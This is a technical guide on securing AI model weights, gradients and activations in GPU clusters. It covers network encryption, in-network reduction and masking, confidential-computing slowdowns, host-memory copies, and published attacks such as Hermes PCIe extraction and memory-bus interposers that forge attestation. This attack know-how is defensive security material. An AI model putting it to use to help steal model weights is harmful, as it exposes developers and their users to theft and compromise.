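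For an Ethernet cluster, end-to-end encryption should come first. Where someone might tap a cable, adding MACsec is worthwhile because it also protects the messages that switches send each other. MACsec adds 24 to 32 bytes to each packet and TSS adds 28 to 32, so together they add only about 1.5% to a 4-kilobyte packet. Semiconductor Engineering's *Securing Terabit Ethernet For AI* also recommends combining MACsec with end-to-end protocols, but the article promotes Rambus, which sells hardware designs for MACsec, IPsec and TSS.

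An operator may have to rely on MACsec alone if the network cards don't support end-to-end encryption or the switches have to add up gradients. The operator then has to guard the switches as closely as the GPU servers.

### What addresses, sizes and timing reveal

None of these options hides how much data moves or when. Suppose the example model trains on 64 GPUs in eight servers, using sharding and ring-shaped communication. About 138 gigabytes enter each server three times per training step, twice when the GPUs gather weights and once when they add up gradients, for a total of 414 gigabytes. An observer who recognises this pattern can divide the total by three and then by two bytes per weight to get an estimate of 69 billion weights, close to the true number of 70 billion.

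The interval between bursts shows how long a training step takes. An observer may be able to work out from the IP addresses how the developer has split the model. When a service splits a model's layers between servers, it sends 16 kilobytes from one server to the next for each token, so the traffic reveals roughly how long a user's prompt is and how quickly the model produces its answer.

This information is worth far less than the weights, but it could help a competitor estimate a model's size and design, or help a thief choose when to start recording. Operators can hide it by adding dummy traffic, but this uses bandwidth that the GPUs need. Encrypting more of the transport headers uses less bandwidth, though it makes faults harder to diagnose. The Ultra Ethernet Consortium's *Ultra Ethernet Specification v1.0.2* (2026) lets operators set the point in each packet where encryption begins.

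### End-to-end encryption usually ends in the network card

The network card decrypts the packets, so their contents are still readable in the card, on the PCIe bus and in memory. An attacker who controls the host can read them without access to the switch.

The network card may be a computer with its own processors and operating system. In *RDMA Encryption on BlueField-3*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a user had set up IPsec in such a card's hardware but could still read messages in plaintext on the card's processor cores. This might be a configuration error, or the cores might handle packets before the encryption hardware does. Either way, an intruder on those cores could read the data.

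Another user reported in *IPSec RDMA using ConnectX-6 DX* that ordinary network traffic left the card encrypted, but RoCE traffic apparently did not. RoCE is the Ethernet protocol that lets a network card write directly into another server's memory, and GPU clusters often use it to carry weights and activations. A reply mentioned a driver bug fixed in Linux 6.15, but didn't establish that this bug caused the problem. These are only two users' reports, but they give operators good reason to test whether the GPU traffic itself is encrypted.

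The host may also handle the keys. In the Ultra Ethernet specification, the card's driver requests a new key from a privileged program on the host, which gets it from a key management system. The driver then loads the key into the card. An attacker with root access to the host could copy an unprotected key and use it to decrypt other servers' traffic in the same domain. The specification also allows encrypted ("wrapped") keys. If only the card can decrypt them, the host never handles them in plaintext.

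*Ultra Ethernet's Design Principles* leaves host memory outside the scope of TSS and says operators are expected to combine TSS with other protections, such as TDISP, a PCIe standard for connecting devices securely to confidential virtual machines.

### InfiniBand offers much less encryption

MACsec is an Ethernet standard, so an operator cannot simply turn it on in an InfiniBand cluster. NVIDIA's manual for the ConnectX-8, a network card that supports both Ethernet and InfiniBand, lists MACsec under Ethernet and no encryption under InfiniBand. The card can also accelerate IPsec and PSP, but these protect IP packets, which InfiniBand's direct transfers between servers' memories don't use.

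NVIDIA's MetroX-3 XC system connects InfiniBand networks at sites up to 40 kilometres apart and encrypts the traffic between them. It does not protect the cables and switches inside each site.

For connections within a cluster, NVIDIA's description of the Quantum-X800, an InfiniBand switch with 144 ports of 800 gigabits per second each, lists in-network computing and "performance isolation" but not encryption. The switch may still support encryption, so buyers would need to check with NVIDIA. Performance isolation limits how much one job can slow another, but it does not hide data. InfiniBand's partition keys don't hide data either, since they are readable labels that control which devices may communicate.

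An operator should assume that weights and activations are readable on every InfiniBand cable and in every switch unless the supplier can show otherwise. Software can encrypt the data before it reaches the network card, but this takes processor or GPU time and prevents the switches from adding up gradients in the usual way.

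## In-network reduction: keep it, turn it off, or compute on masked data

End-to-end encryption prevents switches from reading gradients or adding them up. Operators of large training clusters often want the switches to do this addition because it nearly halves the data each GPU sends. They can let the switches read plaintext, turn off in-network reduction and lose the saving, or mask the gradients in a way that lets the switches add them and the GPUs recover the sum.

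### How SHARP adds up an array

Without help from the switches, GPUs often run an all-reduce in a ring. With *N* GPUs, each one cuts its array into *N* chunks. The GPUs pass chunks around the ring, adding their own values as they go, and after *N* − 1 steps each GPU has the finished total for one chunk. Another *N* − 1 steps carry the finished chunks to every GPU. Each step moves 1/*N* of the array, so each GPU sends

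2(*N* − 1)/*N* × the size of the array.

SHARP, NVIDIA's in-network reduction, replaces the ring with a tree:

1. Management software picks a group of switches and arranges them in an aggregation tree, with the servers at the bottom and one switch at the top.
2. Each server sends its array to the switch above it, piece by piece.
3. That switch waits for the matching piece from every server below it, adds the pieces together and sends a single sum up the tree.
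4. The switches higher up add these sums in the same way, until the top switch has the total.
5. The total travels back down, and each switch copies it to all of its branches.

With in-network reduction, each GPU sends its array only once. For eight GPUs and a 1-gigabyte array, each GPU sends 1 gigabyte instead of the 1.75 it would send in a ring. With 512 GPUs, the ring would need almost 2 gigabytes per GPU. The cables between switches also carry less because, as NVIDIA notes in its SHARP manual, the data shrinks at each switch that adds arrays together.

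The first version of SHARP handled only the small arrays common in scientific computing. The second added support for large arrays, and NVIDIA credits it with 17% faster training of BERT, a small language model by today's standards, in a 2021 benchmark. NVIDIA also says a large service provider gained 10–20% on its own AI workloads. The third version lets several jobs use the switches at once, so a single switch may now add up gradients for several customers.

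NVLink SHARP does the same addition in the NVLink switches that connect GPUs inside a server. These switches also offer multicast, in which a GPU sends data once and the switch copies it to the other GPUs. Multicast is useful even when the GPUs do the adding themselves. NVIDIA's *3x Faster AllReduce with NVSwitch and TensorRT-LLM MultiShot* describes an all-reduce that takes two steps, compared with 14 for a ring of eight GPUs. Each GPU first collects all the copies of one chunk and adds them up, then multicasts the total. With eight GPUs, each sends seven-eighths of its array in the first step and one-eighth in the second, so it sends no more data than it would with in-network reduction.

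### What a switch learns from the numbers it adds

Individual gradients reveal more than their sum, so an attacker would learn most from the switches at the bottom of the tree. Switches higher up receive only sums over many servers. Training software can reduce the exposure by first summing the gradients of a server's eight GPUs over NVLink, so the server's network cards send only the combined result.

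The total gradient passes through every switch in the tree on its way down. An attacker who reads it may learn little about individual training examples, but can use it to work out the weights. If a company is fine-tuning a published model, the attacker already has the starting weights. At each step, the optimiser uses the total gradient to update the weights by a fixed rule, so an attacker who records every total and knows the optimiser's settings could apply the same updates to their own copy. Rounding differences and missed steps would make the copy drift from the original, but it might still be close enough to be useful. If training starts from secret random weights, the attacker would also need a checkpoint.

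Each GPU's partial sums of a layer's activations are hard to interpret alone, but an NVLink switch that adds them up has the complete activations, from which an attacker can recover the user's text.

Switches only need to forward weights, not add them together. An operator could therefore encrypt the weights end to end and expose only the gradients to the switches, if the communication software can treat the two kinds of traffic differently.

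### Why AES-GCM ciphertexts cannot be added

The sum of two AES-GCM ciphertexts does not decrypt to the sum of the two messages, because AES-GCM applies exclusive-or to each bit separately, while addition carries from one bit to the next.

The authentication tag is a second obstacle, because a switch without the key cannot produce a valid one for the sum. This leaves an operator with four options:

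| Option | What an intruder on the switch can read | Main costs |
|---|---|---|
| Trust the switch with the keys | Everything the switch adds | The operator must guard every switch in the tree like a GPU server |
| Attest the switch | Nothing, if the switch's protection holds | Requires switches built for it and new checks after firmware updates |
| Turn reduction off and encrypt end to end | Addresses, sizes and timing | Almost twice the traffic in a large ring, and the GPUs do the adding |
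| Mask the numbers before sending them | Masked numbers, plus addresses, sizes and timing | Processing time, weaker protection for floating-point numbers and no built-in detection of tampering |

Trusting the switches is the simplest option, but the keys may have to go to many devices. Chrapek, Khalilov and Hoefler (2023) point out in *HEAR* that when routes change dynamically, nobody knows in advance which switches will take part, so all of them need the keys. SHARP's management software chooses the reduction tree, which makes it easier to know which switches need keys. However, anyone who takes over that software may be able to choose which switches handle the data. According to NVIDIA's *Changes and New Features*, the software no longer needs superuser privileges when it runs inside NVIDIA's network management product, which should limit what an intruder gains by taking over the software.

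In the Protected PCIe mode of its eight-GPU Hopper servers, NVIDIA already places the GPUs and four NVLink switches under one confidential virtual machine and attests the configuration of both. This covers only the switches inside the server. Checking a network switch only at the start of a job might not be enough, because NVIDIA now lets operators upgrade switch firmware while SHARP jobs are running. A customer relying on attestation would need a new report after each upgrade.

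How much a job slows down without in-network reduction depends on how long its GPUs wait for the network. If SHARP makes a job 17% faster, disabling it lowers throughput by about 15%. A job that overlaps most of its communication with computation would lose less. At the end of a job, SHARP can also print statistics on the data it has added. This setting is off by default, but it can help an operator find jobs that still use the switches to add data.

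### Masks that survive addition

A sender can also hide a number by adding a secret random number, called a mask, instead of using exclusive-or. The addition is modulo a fixed number. If that number is 64, values run from 0 to 63, and 64 wraps around to 0.

Suppose two GPUs want to add 5 and 9, using masks of 40 and 30:

5 + 40 = 45

9 + 30 = 39

45 + 39 = 84, which wraps around to 20

Only 45, 39 and 20 are readable in the switch. The GPUs have the sum of the masks, 70, which wraps around to 6. They subtract 6 from 20 to get 14, the correct answer.

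If the masks are random and secret, 45 is equally likely to stand for any number from 0 to 63, so someone reading it at the switch learns nothing about the 5. But the GPUs must use fresh masks for every number, for the same reason that AES-GCM must never repeat an IV. The range must also be large enough to hold the true total, since a total of 70 would come out as 6.

### How HEAR generates and removes the masks

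HEAR uses this method to protect all-reduce operations from the network. The processes calculate the masks from shared keys with a pseudorandom function, such as AES, so they don't have to send masks to one another. The calculation also uses the position in the array and a counter-like value that changes with every all-reduce, so the masks don't repeat.

If every process simply added its own mask, the receivers would have to calculate the masks of all the processes in order to remove them. Chrapek and colleagues avoid this by making the masks cancel. Number the processes from 0 to *P* − 1, and let *mᵢ* be the mask of process *i*. Every process except the last sends its value *xᵢ* as

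*xᵢ* + *mᵢ* − *mᵢ*₊₁,

and the last sends *xᵢ* + *mᵢ*. When the switches add everything up, each mask except *m*₀ appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Every process can then recover the total by subtracting *m*₀, whether there are two processes or two thousand. In the example above, the first GPU would send 5 + 40 − 30 = 15 and the second would still send 39. The switch gets 54, and subtracting 40 leaves 14.

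This encryption is strong for whole numbers. Chrapek and colleagues base its security on a standard definition, under which attackers learn nothing useful from an encrypted message even if they can have messages they choose encrypted. The masked numbers take no extra space, and the switches need no new hardware.

HEAR assumes that the processes run in a secure environment, such as a confidential virtual machine, or on servers the user trusts. Everything else is untrusted, including the network cards, so HEAR also protects data inside the card, where most end-to-end network encryption ends. If a GPU did the masking, the numbers would also be hidden on the PCIe bus.

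HEAR's masks don't stop tampering. A hostile switch can add 1 to a masked number, and the total will be wrong by 1 without anyone noticing. This could sabotage a training run, though it would not reveal the data. Chrapek and colleagues describe an authentication code that allows addition, but estimate that it could increase the amount of data by more than 200%, which would cancel the saving from in-network reduction. They also know of no such code for floating-point numbers.

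### Floating-point gradients are harder to mask

Gradients are usually floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of significant digits, so adding a huge random mask to a tiny gradient would round the gradient away. HEAR instead multiplies the gradients by a secret factor. For each position in the array, all processes use the same factor. If two gradients are 0.5 and 0.25 and the factor is 12, the switch receives 6 and 3 and returns 9. Dividing by 12 gives the sum of the gradients, 0.75.

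This protection is much weaker. The masked values at the switch still reveal that the first gradient is twice the second, because the shared factor doesn't change their ratio. Anyone who has these values and knows that the first gradient is 0.5 can also work out the factor and recover the second.

Chrapek and colleagues claim security for floating-point numbers only against attackers who see only the encrypted data. In their test, the best strategy for guessing the digits of a single 32-bit number succeeded only about 3.6 times in 10 million, versus 1.2 for random guessing. The test did not cover an attacker who compares the numbers from different GPUs. An alternative version gives each process different masks by turning sums into products, but it loses more precision and works best for numbers in a small range.

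The main floating-point scheme would also need different switches. It adds two bits to the exponent and lets the exponent wrap around, which ordinary floating-point hardware does not do. Unless a switch can emulate this in software, its manufacturer would have to change its addition circuits.

Operators could avoid these problems by converting gradients to whole numbers before masking them, but the sum of 512 numbers can need nine more bits than each number alone. If each gradient takes up 16 bits, that leaves only seven for its value. Using 32-bit whole numbers would solve this but double the data from 1 gigabyte to 2, about as much as a large ring sends. Masking therefore makes most sense for training methods that already compress gradients to a few bits.

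### What HEAR cost in tests

Chrapek and colleagues compared their software, HEAR, with the normal communication library on Piz Daint, a Swiss supercomputer with a 100-gigabit network. They used up to 32 servers, each with two 18-core Intel processors. When adding 16-megabyte arrays of whole numbers, HEAR peaked at 9.5 gigabytes per second, against 11.1 without it. It consistently achieved around 80% of normal throughput across different numbers of processes. For 16-byte messages, where delay matters more, encryption and the other extra work added about 7% to the communication time.

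In simulations of training, one iteration took 3–17.5% longer for three models, including GPT-3, and 31% longer for ResNet-152, an image model whose only communication is all-reduce.

These results don't show how HEAR would perform on a modern GPU cluster. HEAR ran on CPUs, encrypting about 9 gigabytes per second per core and decrypting 18. At those speeds, keeping one 800-gigabit network card busy in both directions would take about 17 cores, and a server with eight cards would need more than 130. Newer processors are faster, but generating the masks on the GPUs would make more sense because the gradients are already there. The comparison with an ordinary communication library also doesn't show how much of SHARP's advantage would remain after masking.

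### Blackwell's confidential mode gives up NVLink multicast

NVIDIA turns off in-network reduction when its Blackwell GPUs run in confidential mode. The GPUs encrypt their NVLink traffic, and the switches have no access to the plaintext. Verma and Drean (2026) report in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* that this disables multicast and that all-reduce falls back to direct transfers between GPUs, in a ring or a tree. The GPUs then do the addition themselves.

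NVLink SHARP's reduction is therefore unavailable too. To use the switch's adders, a program in CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform, must first create a "multicast object", which groups memory on several GPUs. The program can then write to all of them at once or read back the sum of the values stored there.

A switch could in principle copy encrypted data without reading it, as long as all the receiving GPUs shared a key. The two-step all-reduce would then still work, with each GPU sending its array only once. Blackwell's confidential mode does not offer this.

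It is less clear whether multicast works on Hopper. Hopper's eight-GPU mode treats the NVLink switches as trusted, and Verma and Drean think that multicast still works there, which would partly explain why they measured smaller losses on Hopper. But NVIDIA's operations guide for confidential computing (2025) lists all six multicast functions as unsupported in both that mode and single-GPU mode. Unless a later driver changed this, the smaller losses must have another cause. The guide has no column for Blackwell's multi-GPU mode, but Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, confirm that multicast is blocked on the B200.

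### Why one report found a 61% slowdown and another test found 2%

The largest reported loss is a 61% slowdown when SGLang, an open-source program for serving language models, ran Qwen3.5 397B. gentic.news' *Blackwell NVLink Breaks Confidential Compute, 61% Regression Reported*, which is labelled as AI-generated, attributes the slowdown to the lack of multicast. Its source for the figure is a GitHub ticket that the cloud provider Verda Cloud filed and the research firm SemiAnalysis publicised.

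The article doesn't give the number of GPUs, prompt length, number of simultaneous requests or software version. It also doesn't specify what the 61% measures. If each token took 61% longer, throughput would have fallen by only 38%.

Asad and Grunseid tested the same model on eight B200 GPUs, using a version of SGLang with NVIDIA's fixes for confidential computing. With 32 simultaneous requests and 256-token answers, confidential mode reduced throughput by 11.1% for 4,000-token prompts and by 1.9% for 32,000-token prompts.

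Several differences could explain the gap, including a delay unrelated to multicast. After each token, the GPU sends a small result back to the CPU. In confidential mode, the standard version of SGLang waits for this transfer before it prepares the next step. When Asad and Grunseid ran a smaller model on a single GPU, which doesn't use NVLink, the unmodified software lost 34–39% of its throughput. Moving the transfer to a separate worker thread removed nearly all of this loss. In *The Serialized Bridge*, Yin and Wang (2026) also attribute most of the 13–27% loss they measured on Blackwell to the connection between the confidential virtual machine and the GPU.

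Losing multicast can also disable optimizations that don't need it. SGLang can combine an all-reduce with the next calculation, which rescales the activations, in a single GPU program. This saves time because the GPU doesn't have to store the intermediate result and read it back. The program requests a multicast workspace, so without multicast, SGLang falls back to slower, separate operations. Verma and Drean describe NVIDIA's fix, which gives the program ordinary shared GPU memory instead. SGLang can then run the combined program even though multicast is still unavailable.

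The loss also depends on how the model is split across GPUs. In their Qwen test, Asad and Grunseid did not split the attention calculation between GPUs, so it needed no all-reduce. When they split attention between two GPUs in MiniMax-M2.7, the loss grew with prompt length, from 9% at 4,000 tokens to 14.5% at 32,000. Longer prompts produce more activations that the GPUs must send over encrypted NVLink and add up.

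The performance loss also depends on the software. In the MiniMax tests, SGLang used its own all-reduce method, which worked the same way with and without confidential mode. A program that relies heavily on the switches to sum its data would probably slow down more.

A 61% slowdown is therefore plausible for unmodified software, but it is a poor estimate of the slowdown caused by losing multicast. The tests show that software can recover much of the lost speed, although no software change will let the switches add encrypted numbers. The gentic.news article is therefore only partly right to call the performance loss permanent. An operator should install the fixes first, then compare confidential and normal mode using the same model, split and prompts.

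### Ultra Ethernet and UALink face the same conflict

Ultra Ethernet's security layer, TSS, doesn't give switches any keys, so the switches can't add up the contents of the packets it protects. An operator who wants in-network reduction would have to send the gradients without TSS or add the switches to a secure domain. A domain that includes switches should cover only gradients, so that the switches can't also read the weights.

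The same problem arises with UALink, an open alternative to NVLink. A product may support both end-to-end encryption and in-network collectives (all-reduce and similar operations performed by switches) without being able to apply both to the same data. Buyers should ask whether the two features work together and, if so, whether the switch holds the keys or adds masked numbers.

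## Host memory and the PCIe bus

When end-to-end encryption ends at a server's network card, the data still has to cross the PCIe bus, and some of it is copied to host memory on the way. An ordinary server also makes many other copies there, some lasting for days. Operators can delete some of these copies and encrypt most of the rest by running their software in a confidential virtual machine, but researchers with cheap hardware have repeatedly broken that protection.

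### The copies an ordinary server makes

The host's root user and the hypervisor can read every copy in this table, so the third column lists only who else can.

| Copy | How long it lasts | Who else can read it | How to remove or shorten it |
|---|---|---|---|
| File cache: the operating system's copy of a weight file | Until other programs need the memory, often days | Any program with permission to read the file | Load the file with direct reads that skip the cache, or drop it from the cache after loading |
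| Pinned transfer buffers: memory that stays in place so that the GPU can copy from it | Seconds in use, but old contents may remain until the program exits | The serving program and the GPU | Use small buffers and overwrite them after loading |
| Memory registered for RDMA: areas that a network card can access without the CPU | Often the whole job | Remote machines with a connection and the area's access key | Register only small buffers and cancel the registration after use |
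| Offloaded KV cache | Minutes to hours, or longer if servers share it | Other servers that share the cache | Set a short expiry time and encrypt each customer's cache under a separate key |
| Offloaded expert weights | As long as the service runs | The serving program | Use enough GPUs to keep the whole model in HBM |
| Checkpoint staging | Minutes, several times a day | The program that writes to storage | Encrypt the checkpoint before staging it, and clear the buffer after writing |
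| Swap: memory that the operating system has moved to a drive | Until new data overwrites it, even after a restart | Anyone who takes an unencrypted drive | Turn swap off, or encrypt it under a new random key at each start |
| Crash dumps: memory saved to a drive after a failure | Until someone deletes them | Support staff and anyone with access to the dump server | Turn dumps off, or leave model data out and encrypt the rest |

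Stopping the program that loaded a model does not clear the model from the file cache, because the operating system manages that cache. Linux normally leaves old data in freed memory until another program needs the space, though administrators can turn on an option that clears it immediately. Engineers may also send crash dumps off-site to a supplier for diagnosis.

Servers move a conversation's KV cache from HBM to host memory when the user pauses, so that the GPU doesn't have to recompute it when the user returns. In the example model, the cache for the 4,112-token medical prompt is about 1.35 gigabytes, so one terabyte of host memory could hold the caches for about 740 prompts of that length. The weights needed to turn the KV cache back into text may be in the same server's file cache.

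Mixture-of-experts models divide some layers into many "experts" and use only a few for each token. A server without enough HBM for all the experts can keep some in host memory and copy them to the GPU as needed. Those weights then cross the PCIe bus while the service is running, so an attacker recording the bus doesn't have to wait for a restart to capture them.

### What GPUDirect RDMA avoids

With GPUDirect RDMA, the network card reads and writes GPU memory directly, so activations and gradients from other servers skip host memory and won't appear in a dump of it.

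GPUDirect RDMA lets data bypass host memory, but the data still crosses the network card and the PCIe bus in plaintext. Root access to the host remains dangerous because the host's drivers control which parts of GPU memory the network card can reach. GPUDirect RDMA also doesn't change how the server handles weight files on local drives, offloaded caches or crash dumps. The related GPUDirect Storage feature lets weight files and checkpoints bypass host memory too, but they still travel over PCIe. Operators usually have to give up GPUDirect RDMA when they turn on a confidential-computing GPU mode.

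### Hermes rebuilt models from PCIe traffic

Zhu, Cheng and colleagues showed in *Hermes Attack* (2020, presented at USENIX Security 2021) that a recording of the PCIe bus can contain everything needed to copy a neural network. They used a commercial protocol analyser to record the traffic between a computer and its GPU while a network classified a single image. They did this with three consumer GPUs, the GeForce GT 730, GTX 1080 Ti and RTX 2080 Ti.

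Only 1–2% of the packets were useful, and many arrived out of order. Zhu and colleagues had first run known networks and recorded which GPU program handled each type of layer. They used this record to identify the unknown network's layers, work out their sizes and find the weights.

The researchers rebuilt three image-recognition models, which had about 0.27, 0.54 and 15 million weights. Rebuilding each model took 5 to 17 minutes. The copies were exactly as accurate as the originals on 10,000 test images.

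The example language model is more than 4,000 times larger than the largest of these. The analyser had 8 gigabytes of memory, half for each direction of traffic. That was already too little to record a 500-megabyte image model, because the GPU's commands and other overhead took up so much space. Zhu and colleagues suggested using an analyser with 64 gigabytes or recording a few layers at a time.

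Overhead probably grows much more slowly than model size. The 15-million-weight model was 55 times larger than the smallest one but produced at most 4.4 times as many packets from the host to the GPU. If overhead did grow in proportion to model size, loading 17.5 gigabytes of weights onto one GPU would produce about 140 gigabytes of traffic.

An attacker would also have to record all eight GPUs, either with eight devices or by moving one device between restarts. The recording hardware would need to keep up with current PCIe connections, which are several times faster than those Zhu and colleagues recorded. In other ways, though, language models are easier to rebuild, because the same type of layer repeats dozens of times and many designs are public. Jain and colleagues add that serving software places the weights in large, continuous blocks in a predictable order, which makes raw recordings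 easier to interpret.

Hermes is therefore strong evidence that operators should encrypt PCIe traffic, but it gives little indication of how much work stealing a large language model this way would take. Zhu and colleagues noted that ordinary GPUs couldn't encrypt this traffic at the time. NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs now can in confidential-computing mode, but Jain and colleagues report that most inference still runs without that mode.

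### What a confidential virtual machine encrypts

Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP are technologies for confidential virtual machines. In both, the CPU's memory controller encrypts data written to DRAM and decrypts data read from it, so the data is plaintext in the CPU's cores and caches. According to Gu and colleagues, each virtual machine has its own temporary key.

*AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) explains that a small security processor on AMD's CPU chip generates that key and loads it into the memory controller over a connection that the hypervisor cannot reach. Someone with root access to the host can therefore read only ciphertext. Newer AMD processors can hide even the ciphertext from the hypervisor if the operator turns this feature on.

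The hypervisor still decides where in physical memory the virtual machine's data goes, so it could try to swap one encrypted page for another. SEV-SNP keeps a table of which virtual machine owns each 4-kilobyte page and the address where that page should appear. If a memory access doesn't match the table, the CPU raises an error. TDX instead lets only trusted Intel firmware manage the address tables.

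Network cards and drives normally can't read a virtual machine's private memory, so the virtual machine exchanges data with them through shared pages, which the CPU does not encrypt with the virtual machine's key. Software must encrypt the data before putting it there. GPU traffic uses bounce buffers in the same shared memory. On recent AMD processors, Trusted I/O gives a device direct access to private memory once the device has proved its identity.

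The file cache, offloaded KV cache and offloaded expert weights can stay in private memory, where the host can't read them. RDMA buffers usually have to be in shared memory, so the host can read them unless the application encrypts their contents first. Swap and crash dumps go to a disk that the host may control, so the virtual machine needs its own disk encryption.

### Why server memory encryption is weaker than AES-GCM

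The CPU would need extra memory and bandwidth to give every small block of DRAM a fresh IV and an authentication tag, as AES-GCM does for messages. Intel's older SGX, which protects individual programs, originally offered stronger guarantees on PCs, but for only 512 megabytes of memory. Intel dropped those guarantees on servers so that SGX could cover up to 1 terabyte.

Server CPUs use the block's physical address in place of a changing IV, so the same data at the same address produces the same ciphertext until the key changes. If a program stores a number from 0 to 15 at one address, an attacker who has already seen the ciphertext for all 16 values can recognise the next one without knowing the key. If an attacker puts old ciphertext back, the CPU also decrypts it as though it were current.

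This kind of lookup is little use for stealing weights directly, because a 16-byte block holds eight 16-bit weights and the attacker doesn't have a list of their possible values. Signing keys are much easier targets because some common signing programs repeatedly select values from a small table.

### Cheap hardware has broken this protection

All five attacks below assume the attacker controls the host's software and can tamper with the server's memory modules, usually during one brief visit. The costs cover equipment but not labour. The BadRAM figure comes from SecurityWeek, the Battering RAM figure from KU Leuven, the WireTap figure from SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*, and the TEE.fail and DDRop figures from the researchers behind those attacks.

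| Attack | Cost | What it broke | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM (2024) | $10 | SEV-SNP | Forged attestation reports |
| Battering RAM (2025) | Under €50 | SGX and SEV-SNP with DDR4 memory | Read and changed SGX-protected memory |
| WireTap (2025) | Under $1,000 | SGX with DDR4 memory | Extracted an attestation key |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Under $1,000 | SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP with DDR5 memory | Extracted attestation and signing keys |
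| DDRop (2026) | $159 | SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP with DDR5 memory | Read a TDX virtual machine's memory and forged attestation |

BadRAM and Battering RAM make two addresses refer to the same physical memory, so an attacker can reach a protected page through an unprotected address. BadRAM does this with a memory module that misreports its size. In a doctoral thesis, Wilke explains that SGX and TDX already checked for such duplicates when a server started, but SEV-SNP did not. AMD has since added a similar check, and its attestation reports show whether the check has run. Battering RAM can evade these checks because its interposer creates the duplicate addresses only after the server has started.

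WireTap and TEE.fail only observe traffic on the memory bus. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) could record just one of a server's 16 or more memory channels. That would be a poor way to copy 140 gigabytes of weights, but by matching ciphertexts during a single signing operation, they extracted the key that a fully updated Intel server uses to prove its identity. They also recovered signing keys from a confidential virtual machine on AMD's Zen 5 processors. AMD's ciphertext hiding didn't prevent this, because it stops the hypervisor from reading ciphertext but doesn't stop a device on the memory bus.

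Estimates of how long the TEE.fail attack takes vary. Schneier (2025) quotes three minutes in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, while *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post by a developer who works with these systems, gives about 15 minutes. Either would fit into a routine maintenance visit.

*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes a more direct threat to weights. It uses an interposer that silently discards selected writes, so the CPU reads old data as if it were new. Unlike earlier DDR5 interposers, it runs at the memory's full speed, which makes it harder to notice. Once it is installed, the attacker can do everything else through software.

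On TDX, De Meulemeester and colleagues used DDRop to switch another customer's virtual machine into debug mode. Each attempt had a 50% chance of success. The hypervisor could then copy the machine's memory in plaintext and restore the original settings, leaving the virtual machine's attestation unchanged. If the virtual machine had a weight file in its cache, the attacker would get the whole file.

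Attackers could tamper with another customer's virtual machine in this way only in TDX's default integrity mode. The optional cryptographic mode, which adds a tag to data in memory, prevents this. But in either mode, attackers could make a virtual machine of their own pass attestation as trusted software. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that the team planned to release the board designs and attack code, so other attackers may not have to develop their own.

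### A forged report can unlock the weights

A company that rents GPUs may store its weights encrypted and release the decryption key only to servers that pass attestation. Chuang and colleagues got around this check by signing false TDX reports with their stolen Intel key and presenting an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own. Both passed, even though the workload was running without any protection. If a company released its key to such a server, the attacker could decrypt the weights without attacking the GPU.

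An attacker doesn't need the key from the company's own server. They could buy another server with a suitable Intel processor, extract its key in private and use it to sign reports for a different machine. They would still have to get the company to connect to that machine, which would be easiest for a dishonest cloud provider. Guards at a data centre can keep interposers out of its servers, but that doesn't prevent this attack because the key can be extracted elsewhere.

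Chuang and colleagues suggest that customers verify a server's location or accept only specific CPUs that they know to be in secure buildings. Intel has designed Platform Ownership Endorsement to let data-centre operators sign a statement that they control a particular machine. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, the tools for it had not yet shipped.

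### Intel and AMD do not plan to fix the physical attacks

Intel and AMD do not promise that these products will stop physical attacks on the memory bus. Intel (2025) did not plan to issue a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws, for WireTap or Battering RAM. Intel kept physical attacks out of scope in *TEE.fail* (2025), after researchers extended them to DDR5. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) rules out mitigations for TEE.fail, and AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* rules them out for a reported attack that needs access to the motherboard.

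Chuang and colleagues report that Intel can't change the memory encryption engine through a microcode update. *TEE Anchor* (2026) also concludes that CPUs need new hardware to stop producing the same ciphertext for the same data. Servers already in use will therefore remain vulnerable to devices that read traffic on the memory bus.

*TEE Anchor* points out that these attacks require access to the machine, so servers in well-guarded data centres are safer. This argument is reasonable for an AI company that owns its data centre and controls who opens the servers, but less convincing for a cloud customer. Asad and colleagues explain that SEV-SNP trusts the company hosting the hardware not to attack it physically, but distrusts whoever runs the hypervisor, and these are usually the same company. De Meulemeester and colleagues also warn that someone could install an interposer during delivery,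 or a government could compel a provider to give it access.

Intel recommends its cryptographic integrity mode, available on 5th-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors, against attacks like Battering RAM, and the DDRop results are another reason to turn it on. Operators should also inspect memory modules on delivery and after every repair, and never let a technician work alone on an open server. Deleting the file cache after loading the weights leaves less for an attacker to copy, even inside a confidential virtual machine.

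### Some attacks need only software

Researchers have also broken SEV-SNP without physical access to the server. *Mior* (2026) describes an attack in which a malicious hypervisor redirects data inside AMD's processor while SEV-SNP is starting up. The hypervisor can then read and change a confidential virtual machine's memory or forge its attestation. With *SKYFALL*, privileged software on the host can recover data that a confidential virtual machine has left in the CPU's cache. AMD assigned this flaw a CVE.

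Firmware and microcode updates can fix many flaws of this kind, so customers should check the versions in the attestation report before sending weights. That check isn't enough on AMD's EPYC Milan processors, the first generation with SEV-SNP. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracts the secret from which a Milan processor derives its attestation keys. An attacker who has that secret can forge a report showing up-to-date firmware, so developers should not release valuable weights based on a Milan attestation report alone.

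## GPU memory: access control without encryption

Weights can cross host memory and the PCIe bus in encrypted form, but the GPU decrypts them on arrival. NVIDIA's confidential mode restricts access to HBM, but the best available evidence suggests it doesn't encrypt the data stored there. Anyone who gets past the restrictions can therefore read the weights directly.

### Why the weights are in plaintext

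Most models use all their weights for every token, so the GPUs have to read every weight from HBM each time they generate a token. In the example model, each of the eight GPUs reads 17.5 gigabytes per pass. A B300 can read roughly 8 terabytes per second, so each pass takes at least 2.2 milliseconds, and the next pass starts immediately.

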